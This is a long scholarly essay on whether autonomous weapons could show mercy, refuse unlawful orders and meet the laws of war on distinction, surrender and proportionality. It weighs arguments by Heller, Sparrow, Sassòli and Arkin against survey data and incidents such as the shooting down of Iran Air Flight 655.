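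An army can't recruit soldiers who feel compassion but never fear or rage. Heller argues that anyone who counts the civilians saved by compassion must also count those whom soldiers killed on purpose, and he is almost certain that the second number is far higher. Researchers can test this claim against records of soldiers' conduct.

Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that no criticism of autonomous weapons depends on thinking that soldiers are mostly good. They worry about killing that becomes systematic and anonymous, with no individual exercising judgement, and they say such conditions have enabled battlefield misconduct before. If so, taking hatred out of war would not make it safe, because people can kill methodically without hating anyone.

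Heller rejects this argument in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), objecting that Schwarz and Renic never explain why a machine's ignorance of the value of life should lead to more violence. He says his own case is consequentialist, meaning it depends entirely on results. In his view, a state that wants to use an autonomous weapon must show that the weapon complies with IHL at least as well as soldiers do in the situation at hand. If such weapons can never reduce suffering by complying better than soldiers, he says he will "happily" join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

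Heller's last reply sides with the sergeant at Anzio. An enemy soldier has been trained to kill, and if the British leave him alive, Heller writes, "that is precisely what he will do later". The German in the sunshine might have gone on to execute prisoners of war or murder Jews. Leveringhaus admits that it would be wrong to show mercy to members of a genocidal militia on their way to a massacre, but he thinks occasional mercy is unlikely to harm an army. Heller answers that this is true only while mercy remains rare. If enough soldiers refuse to shoot, their side will lose, and that side may be the one defending itself against aggression.

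Heller overstates what anyone can know about the spared man. He admits that the soldiers could not tell what the German would do later, and the man might just as well have been captured the next week or never have hit anybody. The sergeant had a better argument, because he could point to a specific and immediate danger to his own men. A soldier who spares an enemy always puts some of the risk on his comrades.

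### Restraint by design

Some of the restraint that soldiers show out of pity could be programmed into a machine. Its designers could forbid it to fire on anyone who is bathing or half-dressed, or on a lone soldier who is not holding a weapon. Commanders already issue rules of engagement that are stricter than the law. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that such a machine would weaken their argument about the full use of permission, though they see few signs that any state plans to build one. They add that a machine that copied human behaviour might also use too much force, as people do out of fear or revenge.

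If designers programmed a machine never to fire on a man holding up his trousers, enemy soldiers who learned of the rule would start doing the same to avoid being shot. Merciful soldiers mostly avoid this problem because they can notice when a trick is being repeated. The designers could keep the rule secret or vary it, but that would make the machine's behaviour harder to check.

Even if a machine could be programmed to hold its fire, it is less clear that it would be showing mercy. Shany and Shereshevsky point out that its restraint would be scripted, so nobody on the battlefield would be making a choice. One way to test whether choice is what matters is to consider a machine that draws a random number before each shot and holds its fire one time in ten. Nobody could predict whom it would spare, and its targets would have as much reason to hope as if they faced a soldier who spares one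 enemy in ten. Yet few people would call this merciful. Orwell held his fire because of something he saw in the man, while the random machine responds to nothing about the person in front of it. If that difference matters, mercy requires more than an unpredictable outcome, and its value lies in recognising someone as a fellow creature.

A rule against firing on bathers does respond to something about the person, and the designers may have written it out of compassion. If so, they are showing mercy in advance to people they will never meet. Much of the law of war works this way. A soldier who surrenders no longer has to rely on his captor's kindness, because the law forbids the captor to kill him. Most prisoners would presumably prefer the rule, because reliable restraint matters much more to someone whose life is at stake than whether anyone feels compassion at the time.

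Like the rules about children, such a rule cannot cover an appeal that its author never imagined. A machine with broad enough recognition abilities might detect such an appeal without feeling anything.

### Refusing an order

Soldiers can also refuse orders to kill. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that a machine without moral judgement could not resist an immoral order as a human soldier might, so it would be far easier to use for crimes. Human Rights Watch relies on the same idea in its example of the dictator whose troops may turn on him.

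Heller replies that engineers could build the refusal in. In Arkin's design, the machine's permanent memory would hold the laws of war, and nobody could change them without "two-key permission". Such a weapon would not attack anyone it had identified as a civilian, even if its operator wanted it to. Soldiers can disobey unlawful orders, but they can also obey them, and Heller thinks they are far more likely to obey, given how many civilians soldiers deliberately kill.

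Massacres are evidence that many soldiers obeyed orders to kill. There are few records of the orders that other soldiers refused, or that commanders never gave because they expected a refusal. A count of atrocities will therefore underestimate how often the possibility of refusal prevents killing. Obedience could still be much more common than refusal.

The two-key lock would stop an angry lieutenant who wants to destroy a village, but not a government that holds both keys or orders a new version without the lock. A government might also get around the lock by changing what the machine counts as a civilian, for instance by classing every man of fighting age in a district as a fighter. A dictator may need only a few technicians to do this in place of his troops. Autonomous weapons could therefore reduce the crimes that soldiers commit on their own initiative while making it easier for governments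 to commit crimes as policy.

Some orders are lawful but still wrong. Zając notes that an autonomous weapon would never refuse to fight on the grounds that the war was unjust. Ordinary soldiers' conscience is now one obstacle to unjust wars, and he accepts that losing it would be a valid concern. Programming the laws of war into the weapon would not help, because those laws apply equally to both sides, whichever side started the war. But soldiers on the just side can also refuse to fight, so a country defending itself may welcome weapons that will not refuse.

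### Six civilians and eighty fighters

In an invented example, an infantry unit has 1,000 encounters, each with one person. Of these people, 200 are civilians and 800 are fighters whom the unit may lawfully kill. Human soldiers wrongly kill 6 per cent of the civilians, spare 10 per cent of the fighters and kill the rest. In the same encounters, a machine wrongly kills only 3 per cent of the civilians but kills all the fighters.

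| | People decide | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians wrongly killed | 12 | 6 |
| Fighters killed | 720 | 800 |
| Fighters spared | 80 | 0 |
| Total deaths | 732 | 806 |

The 6 per cent already includes the effects of compassion, fear and anger on civilians, so critics cannot count the protection of civilians again as a separate benefit of using people. The 10 per cent also favours the critics' case. Heller cites a figure from Vietnam, where about 90 per cent of soldiers fired at the enemy, but those who didn't fire may have been frightened or badly placed rather than merciful.

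By Heller's standard, the machine is better. It breaks the law half as often, and the eighty fighters do not count because killing them is lawful. Someone who simply counts deaths would choose the soldiers, who kill 74 fewer people.

Between these positions, the answer depends on *v*, the value of a spared fighter's life compared with a civilian's, and *h*, the average harm a spared fighter goes on to do, measured on the same scale. People do better than the machine when 80 × (*v* − *h*) is greater than 6, that is, when *v* − *h* is greater than 0.075.

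If a fighter's life counts as much as a civilian's, the eighty men would each have to cause more than 0.925 deaths for the machine to do better, which is a lot for an ordinary war. If two armies of equal size each kill a tenth of the other's soldiers, the average soldier kills 0.1 of a person in the whole war, and a man spared halfway through has only part of the war left to fight. If each spared man causes 0.1 deaths (*h* = 0.1) and his life counts half as much as a civilian's (*v* = 0.5), mercy is worth 32 civilian lives against the machine's 6, so people still do better. The machine does better if *v* falls to 0.15, because mercy is then worth only 4. A commander defending his country might well value an invader's life that low or lower. Members of a genocidal militia might kill several people each, in which case the machine does better even if their lives count in full.

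These sums leave out some important things. If half of the spared fighters die later in the war anyway, mercy has saved forty lives rather than eighty. Sparing them may also help their side win, which could matter more, for better or worse, than anything they do individually.

The mix of people the unit meets matters just as much. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 encounters are with civilians and 200 with fighters, as might happen in a town where insurgents hide among the population. At the same rates, soldiers wrongly kill 48 civilians and the machine 24, while the soldiers spare 20 fighters. Sparing 20 fighters cannot make up for 24 more dead civilians unless a fighter's life is worth more than a civilian's. So the case for keeping soldiers because they are merciful is weakest where there are the most civilians, provided the machine makes fewer mistakes there. Telling civilians from fighters is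 also hardest for machines in such places.

Leveringhaus accepts such trade-offs. He says his argument only requires that autonomous weapons bring large humanitarian gains before an army may replace its soldiers with them. Shany and Shereshevsky likewise allow that a dramatic reduction in suffering could override their objection. Neither gives a figure, and reasonable people could disagree about whether saving six civilians in a thousand encounters is enough. If the designers could also get the machine to spare the same eighty fighters, it would kill fewer civilians than the soldiers do and no more fighters. Anyone who still preferred the soldiers would have to believe that the act of mercy itself is worth six civilian lives.

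## What the law of war asks of whoever decides

The example of the 1,000 encounters assumed that a machine can tell civilians from fighters. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that it cannot, because telling them apart often depends on knowing what people intend. Whether the law requires that knowledge depends on the wording of each rule. Some rules require an attacker only to recognise a sign, such as a uniform, while others may require him to work out what somebody is trying to do, or to weigh things that cannot be measured on the same scale. Most of these rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States is not a party to it but has the same basic duties under customary law, which binds every state.

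### Uniforms

The rule of distinction is in Article 48 of the Protocol. When two regular armies fight, their soldiers wear uniforms, and the uniform alone makes a soldier a lawful target, so an attacker does not need to judge the soldier's intentions. Heller concludes that this part of distinction is a matter of recognising objects, and he extends this to militia members who wear a fixed sign visible at a distance. Human Rights Watch and Heyns both accept that uniforms make the task easier for a machine.

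Machines will still misidentify objects. An anti-tank weapon may attack a bulldozer, for example. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article defending autonomous weapons, argues that such errors make it unlawful to use the weapon in some places but do not make the weapon itself unlawful. That seems right, but it means that a commander has to find out whether anyone is building a road in the area before sending the weapon. Because the weapon only matches shapes, the commander needs common sense about where that matching will go wrong.

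### Civilians who join the fighting

Civilians who take a direct part in hostilities wear no uniform, so an attacker has to identify them by what they do. The 2009 guidance of the International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC, also sets out which acts count. As Every Casualty's *Civilians participating in hostilities* explains, an act must meet all three of these requirements:

1. *Threshold of harm.* The act is likely to damage one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects.
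2. *Direct causation.* The act brings about the harm in a single causal step, or is an integral part of a coordinated operation that does.
3. *Belligerent nexus.* The purpose of the act is to support one side in the conflict to the detriment of the other.

Planting a roadside bomb meets the test, but buying the parts does not, because it leads to the explosion only through further steps. The experts whom the ICRC consulted disagreed about whether building the bomb could ever count. A cook who feeds troops does not take a direct part in hostilities, even at the front. A lookout in an ambush takes a direct part even if the ambush would have succeeded without him. The experts also discussed a woman who kept peeking into a building where troops were hiding, to show the attacking forces where they were. They thought her case depended on how important her information was to a specific operation.

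The guidance explains, in a passage that Heller quotes, that the purpose required for a belligerent nexus lies in the design of the act and "does not depend on the mindset of every participating individual". Personal distress or unwillingness generally makes no difference. If the radio reports by the girl with the goats helped the Taliban carry out a particular attack, she probably met this requirement even though, as Scharre believed, somebody had forced her to make them. Her reluctance was a good reason to spare her, but it did not give her legal protection.

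Not all states and lawyers accept the guidance. Krebsbach (2017), a US military lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Totality of the Circumstances* that it gives too much weight to humanitarian concerns over military necessity and so covers too few acts. A broader test would let soldiers attack more people. It would probably also be harder for a machine to apply, because it would include acts that look less like fighting.

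Heller argues from the guidance that a target's intentions are usually irrelevant, as does the international lawyer Marco Sassòli. In *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2014), Sassòli maintains that targeting requires no subjective value judgement that a machine could not make, and that it depends on the person's status or the objective impression his conduct gives.

The legal criterion is objective in that it concerns a person's act and not his motives, but whether the act meets it may still be hard to see. A man digging beside a road at night may be burying a bomb or mending a pipe. Whether he hates the enemy or needs the money is legally irrelevant, but an attacker must know which of the two things he is doing, and that means knowing what he is trying to bring about. Similarly, a man on a roof with a telephone may be directing mortar fire or talking to his sister.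 *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* accepts that lookouts, phone spotters and bomb-layers can be hard to detect and that object recognition may not be enough.

Nobody needs to read intentions to identify a civilian who is firing a rifle at soldiers. But the law requires someone to infer what the digger or the man on the roof means to do before attacking him. The attacker can infer this from wires, tools and earlier movements, without sharing the man's emotions, provided the inference is good enough.

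### The mother and the toy guns

Human Rights Watch illustrated its argument with a frightened mother who runs towards her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier might share her fear, realise that it was only a game and hold his fire, whereas a machine in his place might detect only two people with guns and a third running at it.

The children are lawful targets only if they are taking a direct part in hostilities, and pointing a toy at a soldier does not count. If the guns are visibly toys, a soldier or a machine needs only to recognise them as toys, not to understand the children. Sassòli argues that even if the children were screaming with hatred and truly wanted to kill the soldier, he could not lawfully fire at them once it was apparent that their pistols were toys.

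Heller then supposes that the toys look exactly like real AK-47s. Neither the soldier nor the machine can now tell by sight that the guns are toys, but they may be able to tell from what the mother says. If she shouts "put your toys down" in a language the soldier does not know, a machine that can translate has the advantage.

Heller concedes that a human would do better than a machine if the woman only screams the children's names. A machine might classify her expression as fear just as accurately, but a person would understand that she is more likely to be afraid of a terrible misunderstanding than to be protecting two young insurgents. A person would also be better at recognising the children's movements as play. The concession matters because the law forbids the attack, and only an understanding of people reveals that it does.

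Heller adds that a real soldier might not show this understanding. He has to read the mother's face correctly, recognise the game, infer from both that the children are not taking part in the fighting, and lower his weapon in time. Heller imagines a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours, has recently seen a close friend killed, and meets two fifteen-year-old boys during a battle. That recruit may well shoot them. Records of soldiers' conduct can show how common such mistakes are but do not change what the rule requires.

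A machine might avoid shooting children who carry toy guns without understanding anyone. As Heyns noted, it could hold its fire until somebody fired at it, and children with toy guns would not trigger it. This works well for a machine on its own. If it is guarding a patrol, waiting could get a soldier killed, so it would have to judge whether the children were a threat.

The law also forgives some of these mistakes. Heller writes that a soldier who misreads the scene and kills the children has violated the principle of distinction. But under the Rendulic rule, from the war crimes trial known as the Hostages Case, a court judges an attacker on the information reasonably available to him at the time. If the guns were perfect replicas that would have deceived a reasonable soldier, he may have committed no violation by killing the children. The law therefore requires him to understand the mother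 only as well as a reasonable person in his position would have. A soldier who reads people unusually well can save more lives, but the law does not require that skill.

### Surrender

Article 41 of the Protocol forbids attacks on anyone who is, or in the circumstances should be, recognised as hors de combat. This includes a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape.

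In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Sparrow (2015) argues that recognising a surrender fundamentally means recognising an intention. The signals differ between countries and types of military unit, and the two sides may disagree about what they are. In Sparrow's account, a surrendering soldier has three intentions: to stop fighting and place himself under the enemy's control, to have the enemy see this, and to make it so plain that the enemy could miss it only by being negligent or unreasonable. The third matters because surrendering is a little like promising: giving the signal sincerely changes the soldier's status. Sparrow sees no reason in principle why a machine could not recognise all this, but in 2015 he expected it to remain difficult for perhaps several decades. His argument concerns ethics rather than law.

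Sassòli and Heller both hold that surrender depends on outward signs. For Sassòli, a person must indicate that he is willing to surrender, and the attacker must become aware of it. Heller points out that a soldier who has privately given up but shows no sign of it remains a lawful target. He cites the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, which describes the usual signs. Soldiers lay down their arms and raise their hands, or stop firing, wave a white flag and come out of shelter. An aircrew waggles the aircraft's wings, and a ship lowers its flag. In Heller's view, a machine needs only to recognise a limited number of behaviours like these.

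Heller is right that the attacker need not look beyond the sign of surrender itself. But he treats the commentary's examples as a closed list, while the commentary describes what soldiers do "in general" and Article 41 requires only a clear expression of an intention to surrender. A soldier trapped under rubble and unable to raise his arms might push his rifle out of reach with his foot and nod repeatedly towards it. He has arguably made himself clear without using any of the standard gestures, but whoever finds him can understand the nod only by working out what he wants to communicate. The law therefore requires the attacker only to recognise standard signals. For improvised ones, the attacker must read an intention, as Sparrow says, though only an intention that the soldier is doing his best to show.

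Article 41 also protects a soldier whose wounds have left him incapable of defending himself. Human Rights Watch gives the example of a robot sentry that has shot an intruder once. The intruder may be badly wounded, slightly wounded, knocked over, or pretending to be hurt. A wound alone does not protect him, so the sentry has to judge whether he can still defend himself, which takes some common sense about bodies and weapons.

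*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that how carefully an attacker must look before firing depends on the attacker's position. Infantry clearing a trench can see and hear the men they are about to shoot, while the crew of a fast aircraft overhead can hardly ever tell who is wounded, and the law does not require them to. The article applies the same reasoning to machines, so what the law requires of a machine depends partly on its distance and sensors. The danger is that an army could then reduce its duties by buying a machine with poor sensors.

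Sparrow proposes three possible standards for how well an army's machines must recognise surrender: as well as soldiers actually do, as well as soldiers would if they made every reasonable effort, or almost perfectly. The words "should be recognised" in Article 41 fit the standard of reasonable effort best. Sparrow argues that machines must meet at least that standard, because we owe surrendering soldiers no less when we send a robot in place of a person. On this view, a machine that replaces infantry in a trench has to notice what careful infantry would notice, while one that replaces an artillery shell does not.

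### Pretending to surrender

Soldiers sometimes fake a surrender and open fire when the enemy comes closer. This is a form of *perfidy*, which means inviting an enemy to trust in the law's protection while intending to betray that trust. Sparrow argues that a machine would have to tell real surrenders from false ones, which is much harder than recognizing a signal of surrender. Otherwise soldiers could raise their hands whenever the machine came near and go back to fighting when it left.

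Recognising a false surrender helps the attacker's own side, but the law does not require it. As Heller reads the law, an attacker must spare a man who has clearly signalled surrender, even if he suspects a trick, until the man does something hostile, such as picking up his weapon again. Sparrow thinks an attacker may sometimes fire earlier, when it is reasonable to conclude that the surrender is false. In his example, a unit that has already faked one surrender signals another. Before attacking it, a machine would have to be very sure that the first signal was false and that the second had the same motive. On either view, the attacker may still choose to respect the signal.

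Heller also doubts that people are better than machines at detecting false surrenders. If they were good at it, he argues, soldiers would have stopped trying the trick long ago. But its continued use proves only that people are sometimes deceived, since a desperate soldier may try a trick that rarely works. A trick that deceives one machine will probably deceive every other machine running the same software.

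Even with better recognition, a machine probably could not take prisoners, which is a further problem that Sparrow raises. If soldiers surrender to it and nobody comes to collect them, they may lawfully rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time. Their enemies might then treat every surrender to a machine as a trick, which Sparrow says would be disastrous. Some hold that a soldier can surrender only to a unit able to take control of him, in which case nobody could surrender to such a machine.

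### How much civilian harm is excessive

Even an attack on a lawful target must be proportionate. Under the Protocol, the expected civilian harm must not be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". An attacker must therefore estimate both the harm and the advantage, then judge whether the harm is excessive.

Armies already have methods for estimating civilian harm, and Heller thinks engineers could build them into a weapon. Military advantage is harder to estimate because it depends on the rest of the campaign. Destroying a bridge may be worth a great deal while enemy tanks are approaching it and almost nothing once they have crossed. Sassòli considers this the greatest difficulty that proportionality poses for autonomous weapons, and says they would need constant updates on the military situation.

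Even with good estimates of civilian harm and military advantage, whoever decides must still compare the two. Heller borrows an example from the lawyer Jeroen van den Boogaard, in which an attack would destroy vital civilian infrastructure as well as one tank with four soldiers in it. There is no common unit for comparing the loss of a water supply with the destruction of a tank. Another lawyer, Elliot Winter, proposes creating one by counting the lives an attack would take and the lives it would save.

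Suppose an attack will kill six civilians and save ten of the attacker's own soldiers. Comparing these numbers settles whether the harm is excessive only if a soldier's life counts as much as a civilian's. If a civilian's life counts double, the harm is twelve against an advantage of ten. Even then, the harm is not clearly excessive, because the treaty does not make an attack unlawful as soon as the harm slightly exceeds the advantage. A prediction of six deaths may also mean either that six people will almost certainly die or that there is a one per cent chance of killing 600, and commanders might reasonably treat these risks differently. Better sensors can improve the prediction, but they cannot determine how much a civilian's life should count or how much harm is too much.

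*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* gives the example of an enemy command centre in a city and assumes that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. That assumption is fair in a hypothetical case, but a real commander has to decide on the number, and the treaty gives no formula for doing so.

To decide whether an attack was proportionate, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Lawyers call this the *reasonable military commander* standard. Human Rights Watch concludes that a robot cannot meet it, because engineers could not reproduce the psychological processes behind human judgement.

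This does not quite follow, because the tribunal's test concerns what a reasonable person would have expected, and a machine might reach the same verdicts by another route. But those verdicts can only be checked against what reasonable people would think, so engineers would need human judgements of many comparable attacks before they could claim that a machine met the standard. Heller replies that there is no reason to believe soldiers apply the rule any better, and notes that many military lawyers doubt whether soldiers can truly apply it. It is hard to see how anyone could test this, since difficult cases have no agreed answers to compare with the decisions of soldiers or machines. He is more convincing about easy cases. A weapon hunting a submarine in empty sea will harm no civilians, and for a target as important as Osama bin Laden, only massive civilian harm would be excessive.

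A commander can also do some of the weighing beforehand. She might order a weapon to destroy a command centre unless it detects more than five civilians inside. The machine then only has to count, because she has already judged that up to five civilian deaths would be acceptable. Sassòli's claim that targeting involves no subjective value judgement is therefore plausible for distinction but much less so for proportionality, where the law requires somebody to weigh values and use common sense to judge what the military advantage is worth. The proportionality rule does not depend on reading intentions, though doing so may help an attacker predict where civilians will go.

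### Care, change and doubt

Article 57 of the Protocol requires constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if circumstances change and make it unlawful. A guest post on the ICRC's law blog, which does not represent the organisation's policy, argues that these duties fall on human attackers, who can sometimes fulfil them by relying on the weapon's software but at other times must stay closely involved themselves.

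Fulfilling the duty to cancel an attack takes a great deal of common sense. Human Rights Watch imagines an autonomous aircraft that has found an enemy leader in a city, where a school bus might drive into the scene. If the aircraft can recognise a bus and has a limit on civilian deaths, its software could call off the strike. Preparing it for a change that nobody had thought of would be harder. Suppose the leader has died in the night, and his family has laid out his body in the courtyard. The aircraft may match his face perfectly and count very few people nearby, although there is no longer any military reason to attack.

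However, the law requires only what is feasible. Heller notes that a cruise missile can take up to 15 minutes to arrive, and much can change on the ground in that time. Sassòli says lawyers will have to work out again what "feasible" means for autonomous weapons. If it covers only what the commander can do after launch, an army could reduce its duty by cutting the radio link. If it covers whatever a careful person in the weapon's place would have noticed, the weapon needs either common sense or a connection to someone who has it. The second reading protects civilians better, and it becomes more compelling the longer the weapon searches, because a weapon that flies for days has far more time than a missile to detect changes.

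The duty to choose the least harmful weapon can be a reason to use an autonomous one. In the example of the command centre, five to ten civilians usually work in the building. A bomb would kill everyone inside. An autonomous drone would kill the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that, if these are the only options, the law requires the commander to use the drone. It adds that only people carry out attacks, and that the commander is attacking the command centre with either weapon. This is its answer to the objection that the drone aims at civilians, whereas the bomb kills them incidentally.

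It would be strange to insist on the bomb when it would kill more cleaners. But the answer works only if the whole mission counts as one attack on one military objective. If a commander sent the drone to clear a town of fighters for a week, the same reasoning would count every civilian it wrongly picked out as incidental harm, and the rule of distinction would have little force. A careful planner would also look for a third option, such as attacking at night, which might spare most of the cleaners and secretaries because they would have gone home. Finding such an option takes ordinary common sense, and the duty to minimise harm legally requires whoever plans the attack to use it.

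Finally, Article 50 requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. This greatly reduces the legal need to read intentions, because an attacker who cannot tell what the man beside the road is doing can obey the law by leaving him alone. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* describes a cautious targeting program that would treat everyone in such cases as a civilian until it had conclusive evidence otherwise. Some bomb-layers would escape, and soldiers would die as a result. An army that wants to stop them lawfully needs someone or something that can read intentions.

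The rule also works only if the attacker realises there is doubt. Suppose a machine classifies 95 per cent of fighters and 95 per cent of civilians correctly, and it surveys a market with 20 fighters and 1,980 civilians. It will label 19 of the fighters as fighters, but also 99 of the civilians. About five out of every six people it labels as fighters are therefore civilians, and a weapon that fired at all of them would violate Article 50 despite its 95 per cent accuracy. To apply the rule, somebody has to know that fighters are rare in a market and demand much stronger evidence there than in a trench.

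## How soldiers and police officers decide in practice

A weapon that sometimes mistakes civilians for fighters may still be an improvement if the soldiers it replaces make that mistake more often. Arkin builds his argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* on this comparison. He is convinced that a machine could behave more ethically in battle than soldiers do, though he does not believe it could be perfectly ethical. Like Heyns, he notes that a robot need not fire early to save itself and feels no anger or fear, and he adds that it could combine reports from many sensors faster than a person can. In *Question autonomous systems is not why but how*, he says people should accept such weapons once they avoid civilian casualties better than soldiers do.

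Arkin admitted that it was too early to tell whether anyone could build such a machine. He was comparing real soldiers, about whom there is evidence, with machines that he hoped would exist one day.

### What soldiers in Iraq admitted

Arkin relied heavily on the MHAT-IV survey, from the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). The team worked in Iraq from 28 August to 3 October 2006, according to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008). It surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*. For the first time, the annual survey included questions about battlefield ethics.

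Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the Marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. In both groups, 17 per cent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents, and well over a third would allow torture in some cases. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, list the soldiers' answers about conduct and reporting, together with those of 2,195 soldiers who answered the same questions a year later:

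| Soldiers who said that they | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| had insulted or cursed noncombatants to their faces | 37% | 34% |
| had damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily | 13% | 14% |
| had hit or kicked a noncombatant unnecessarily | 6% | 6% |
| belonged to a unit that ignored the rules of engagement to accomplish its mission | 6% | 5% |
| would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 44% | 41% |

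Accounts of the 2006 survey disagree about some of the results. Arkin, quoting the original report, writes that 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of Marines did not agree that they would report such a comrade. That means 55 per cent of soldiers would, compared with 44 per cent in the table. The team's headline figure is that about 10 per cent of troops had mistreated noncombatants or damaged property, but in the table 13 per cent of soldiers admitted to property damage alone. These differences don't change the general picture, but they are a reason not to give any single percentage much weight.

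The sample was not typical of the whole army: officials said they had chosen the units exposed to the most combat, HuffPost reported. But some soldiers probably kept quiet about what they had done, even in an anonymous survey. MHAT V, which repeated the survey in 2007, acknowledged that nobody had validated the ethics questions and that there were no norms to compare the answers with.

A more serious problem for Arkin's argument is that none of the questions about conduct covered killing. An autonomous weapon will not kick or curse at anyone, but that does not show it would shoot fewer civilians. In an earlier survey of American troops, published by Charles Hoge and colleagues in 2004, 14 per cent of soldiers and 28 per cent of Marines who had served in Iraq said they had been responsible for the death of a noncombatant. Their answers did not separate murders from accidents or from deaths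 in lawful attacks.

Attitudes also predict behavior poorly. According to Wood (2007), in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, the Army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, told reporters that troops who had such thoughts did not act on them. That cannot be true of the tenth who admitted mistreating people or property, but it may well be true of most of the others.

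The survey supports Arkin's view that emotion makes soldiers behave worse. Soldiers with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels, and losing a team member was also associated with more violations. In 2007, soldiers who screened positive for depression, anxiety or acute stress reported more misconduct, even after the researchers adjusted for time spent outside the base. Warner and colleagues, who studied one brigade in more detail, found that combat intensity was the strongest predictor of misconduct and that post-traumatic stress made no significant difference once they adjusted for combat.

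Soldiers' conduct can also improve. In that brigade, officers led their own men in discussions of film scenes, including the village massacre in *Platoon*. Before the training, 13.6 per cent of 397 soldiers reported damaging property unnecessarily. Three months afterwards, 5 per cent of 421 soldiers did, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36 to 59 per cent. The study had no untrained comparison group, so a change in the fighting might explain some of the improvement. The training may also have taught soldiers which answers their officers wanted. Even so, the results make it hard to treat the figures Arkin quotes as fixed facts about human nature.

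### Civilians mistaken for fighters

Error probably causes more civilian deaths than mistreatment does. Gregory McNeal, an American law professor, reported that failure to identify the target correctly caused about 70 per cent of the cases in which pre-planned American operations harmed civilians in Iraq and Afghanistan. Commanders had knowingly accepted the harm as proportionate in only 8 per cent of cases. Larry Lewis, an analyst who studied a broader range of American incidents in Afghanistan, attributed about half of them to misidentification.

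Both estimates are based on the US military's own records, which cover only the harm that the military recognised. If soldiers kill a farmer and record him as an insurgent, his death is not counted as a mistake, so the true share could be higher than either figure. "Misidentification" also covers both a rifleman who misreads a gesture and a pilot who accurately hits a building that an intelligence officer wrongly chose. A machine would avoid the second kind of mistake only if it had better intelligence.

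Heller describes an American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021. The operators were expecting Islamic State to carry out a suicide attack using a particular make and model of car. They found such a car in the expected place and destroyed it, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force general who investigated blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that fits what one already believes. The operators had discounted signs that they were wrong, such as people moving around the compound unexpectedly and the presence of an American nutrition charity.

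### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both military and civilian aircraft. The airliner was flying in a commercial corridor and sending a civilian identification signal, but it had left almost half an hour late, which made it harder to match with the timetable. One of the ship's operators also picked up a military identification code, probably from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, and the crew concluded that an Iranian F-14 fighter was approaching.

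From then on they believed the aircraft was attacking. Men in the control room called out that it was descending and gaining speed, although the ship's computers recorded it climbing. Some of the crew suggested it might be an airliner. Nobody on the aircraft answered the ship's radio warnings. About seven minutes after take-off, Captain William Rogers fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on board.

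The Navy's investigators called the crew's error "scenario fulfilment" because, under stress, the men fitted new information to the attack they expected. Arkin argues that robots need not be vulnerable to this, and he is right that a machine using the recorded altitude would have detected that the aircraft was climbing. But somebody would still have had to decide whether a climbing aircraft that ignored warnings during a gun battle was hostile enough to shoot down.

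One captain misread the pilot's intentions, but David Carlson, who commanded the frigate USS *Sides* nearby, watched the same aircraft and correctly decided that it was not a threat. The case is strong evidence that a human decision does not guarantee good judgement, but weak evidence that a machine would have judged better than Carlson.

### Fear and exhaustion

Heller argues that such errors are ordinary. In one experiment that he describes, experienced naval officers judged the threat from approaching aircraft in six 18-minute simulated scenarios. They ignored how common each kind of aircraft was and remembered more of the evidence that supported their conclusions. Experience and training made almost no difference. In another experiment, operators of Patriot air defence missiles were more likely to make a mistake when misleading information about an aircraft came early.

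Tiredness makes decisions worse. Heller cites a Norwegian study in which 59 per cent of severely sleep-deprived cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people not positively identified as combatants. In another study, soldiers who had spent 49 minutes on a mentally demanding task became 16 per cent more likely to shoot at a target by mistake. Army Rangers and Navy SEALs who went through simulated combat with little sleep declined more on tests of attention, reaction time, reasoning and memory than people do when drunk.

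These studies cast doubt on the idea that soldiers calmly weigh each life before they fire. They are less useful for estimating how often real soldiers kill the wrong person, because the participants knew they were in an exercise and Heller was collecting evidence for one side. Armies can also control some of the causes of these mistakes, since commanders can let soldiers sleep and keep exhausted ones away from crowded streets.

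Heller doubts that training can do much about these errors. Trainers can teach people to consider the opposite of what they are about to decide, but doing so takes time that soldiers under fire do not have. Heller's doubt is compatible with the improvement in Warner and colleagues' brigade. Officers can teach a soldier not to smash up a house, and he can remember that when he is calm, but it is much harder to teach him to recognise a telephone when he is terrified.

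### How many soldiers fire

Older evidence seems to show that most soldiers are reluctant to kill. S. L. A. Marshall, a US Army historian, claimed in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that only 15 to 25 per cent of American infantrymen in the Second World War fired at the enemy in a given battle. Arkin repeats the 15 per cent figure without questioning it.

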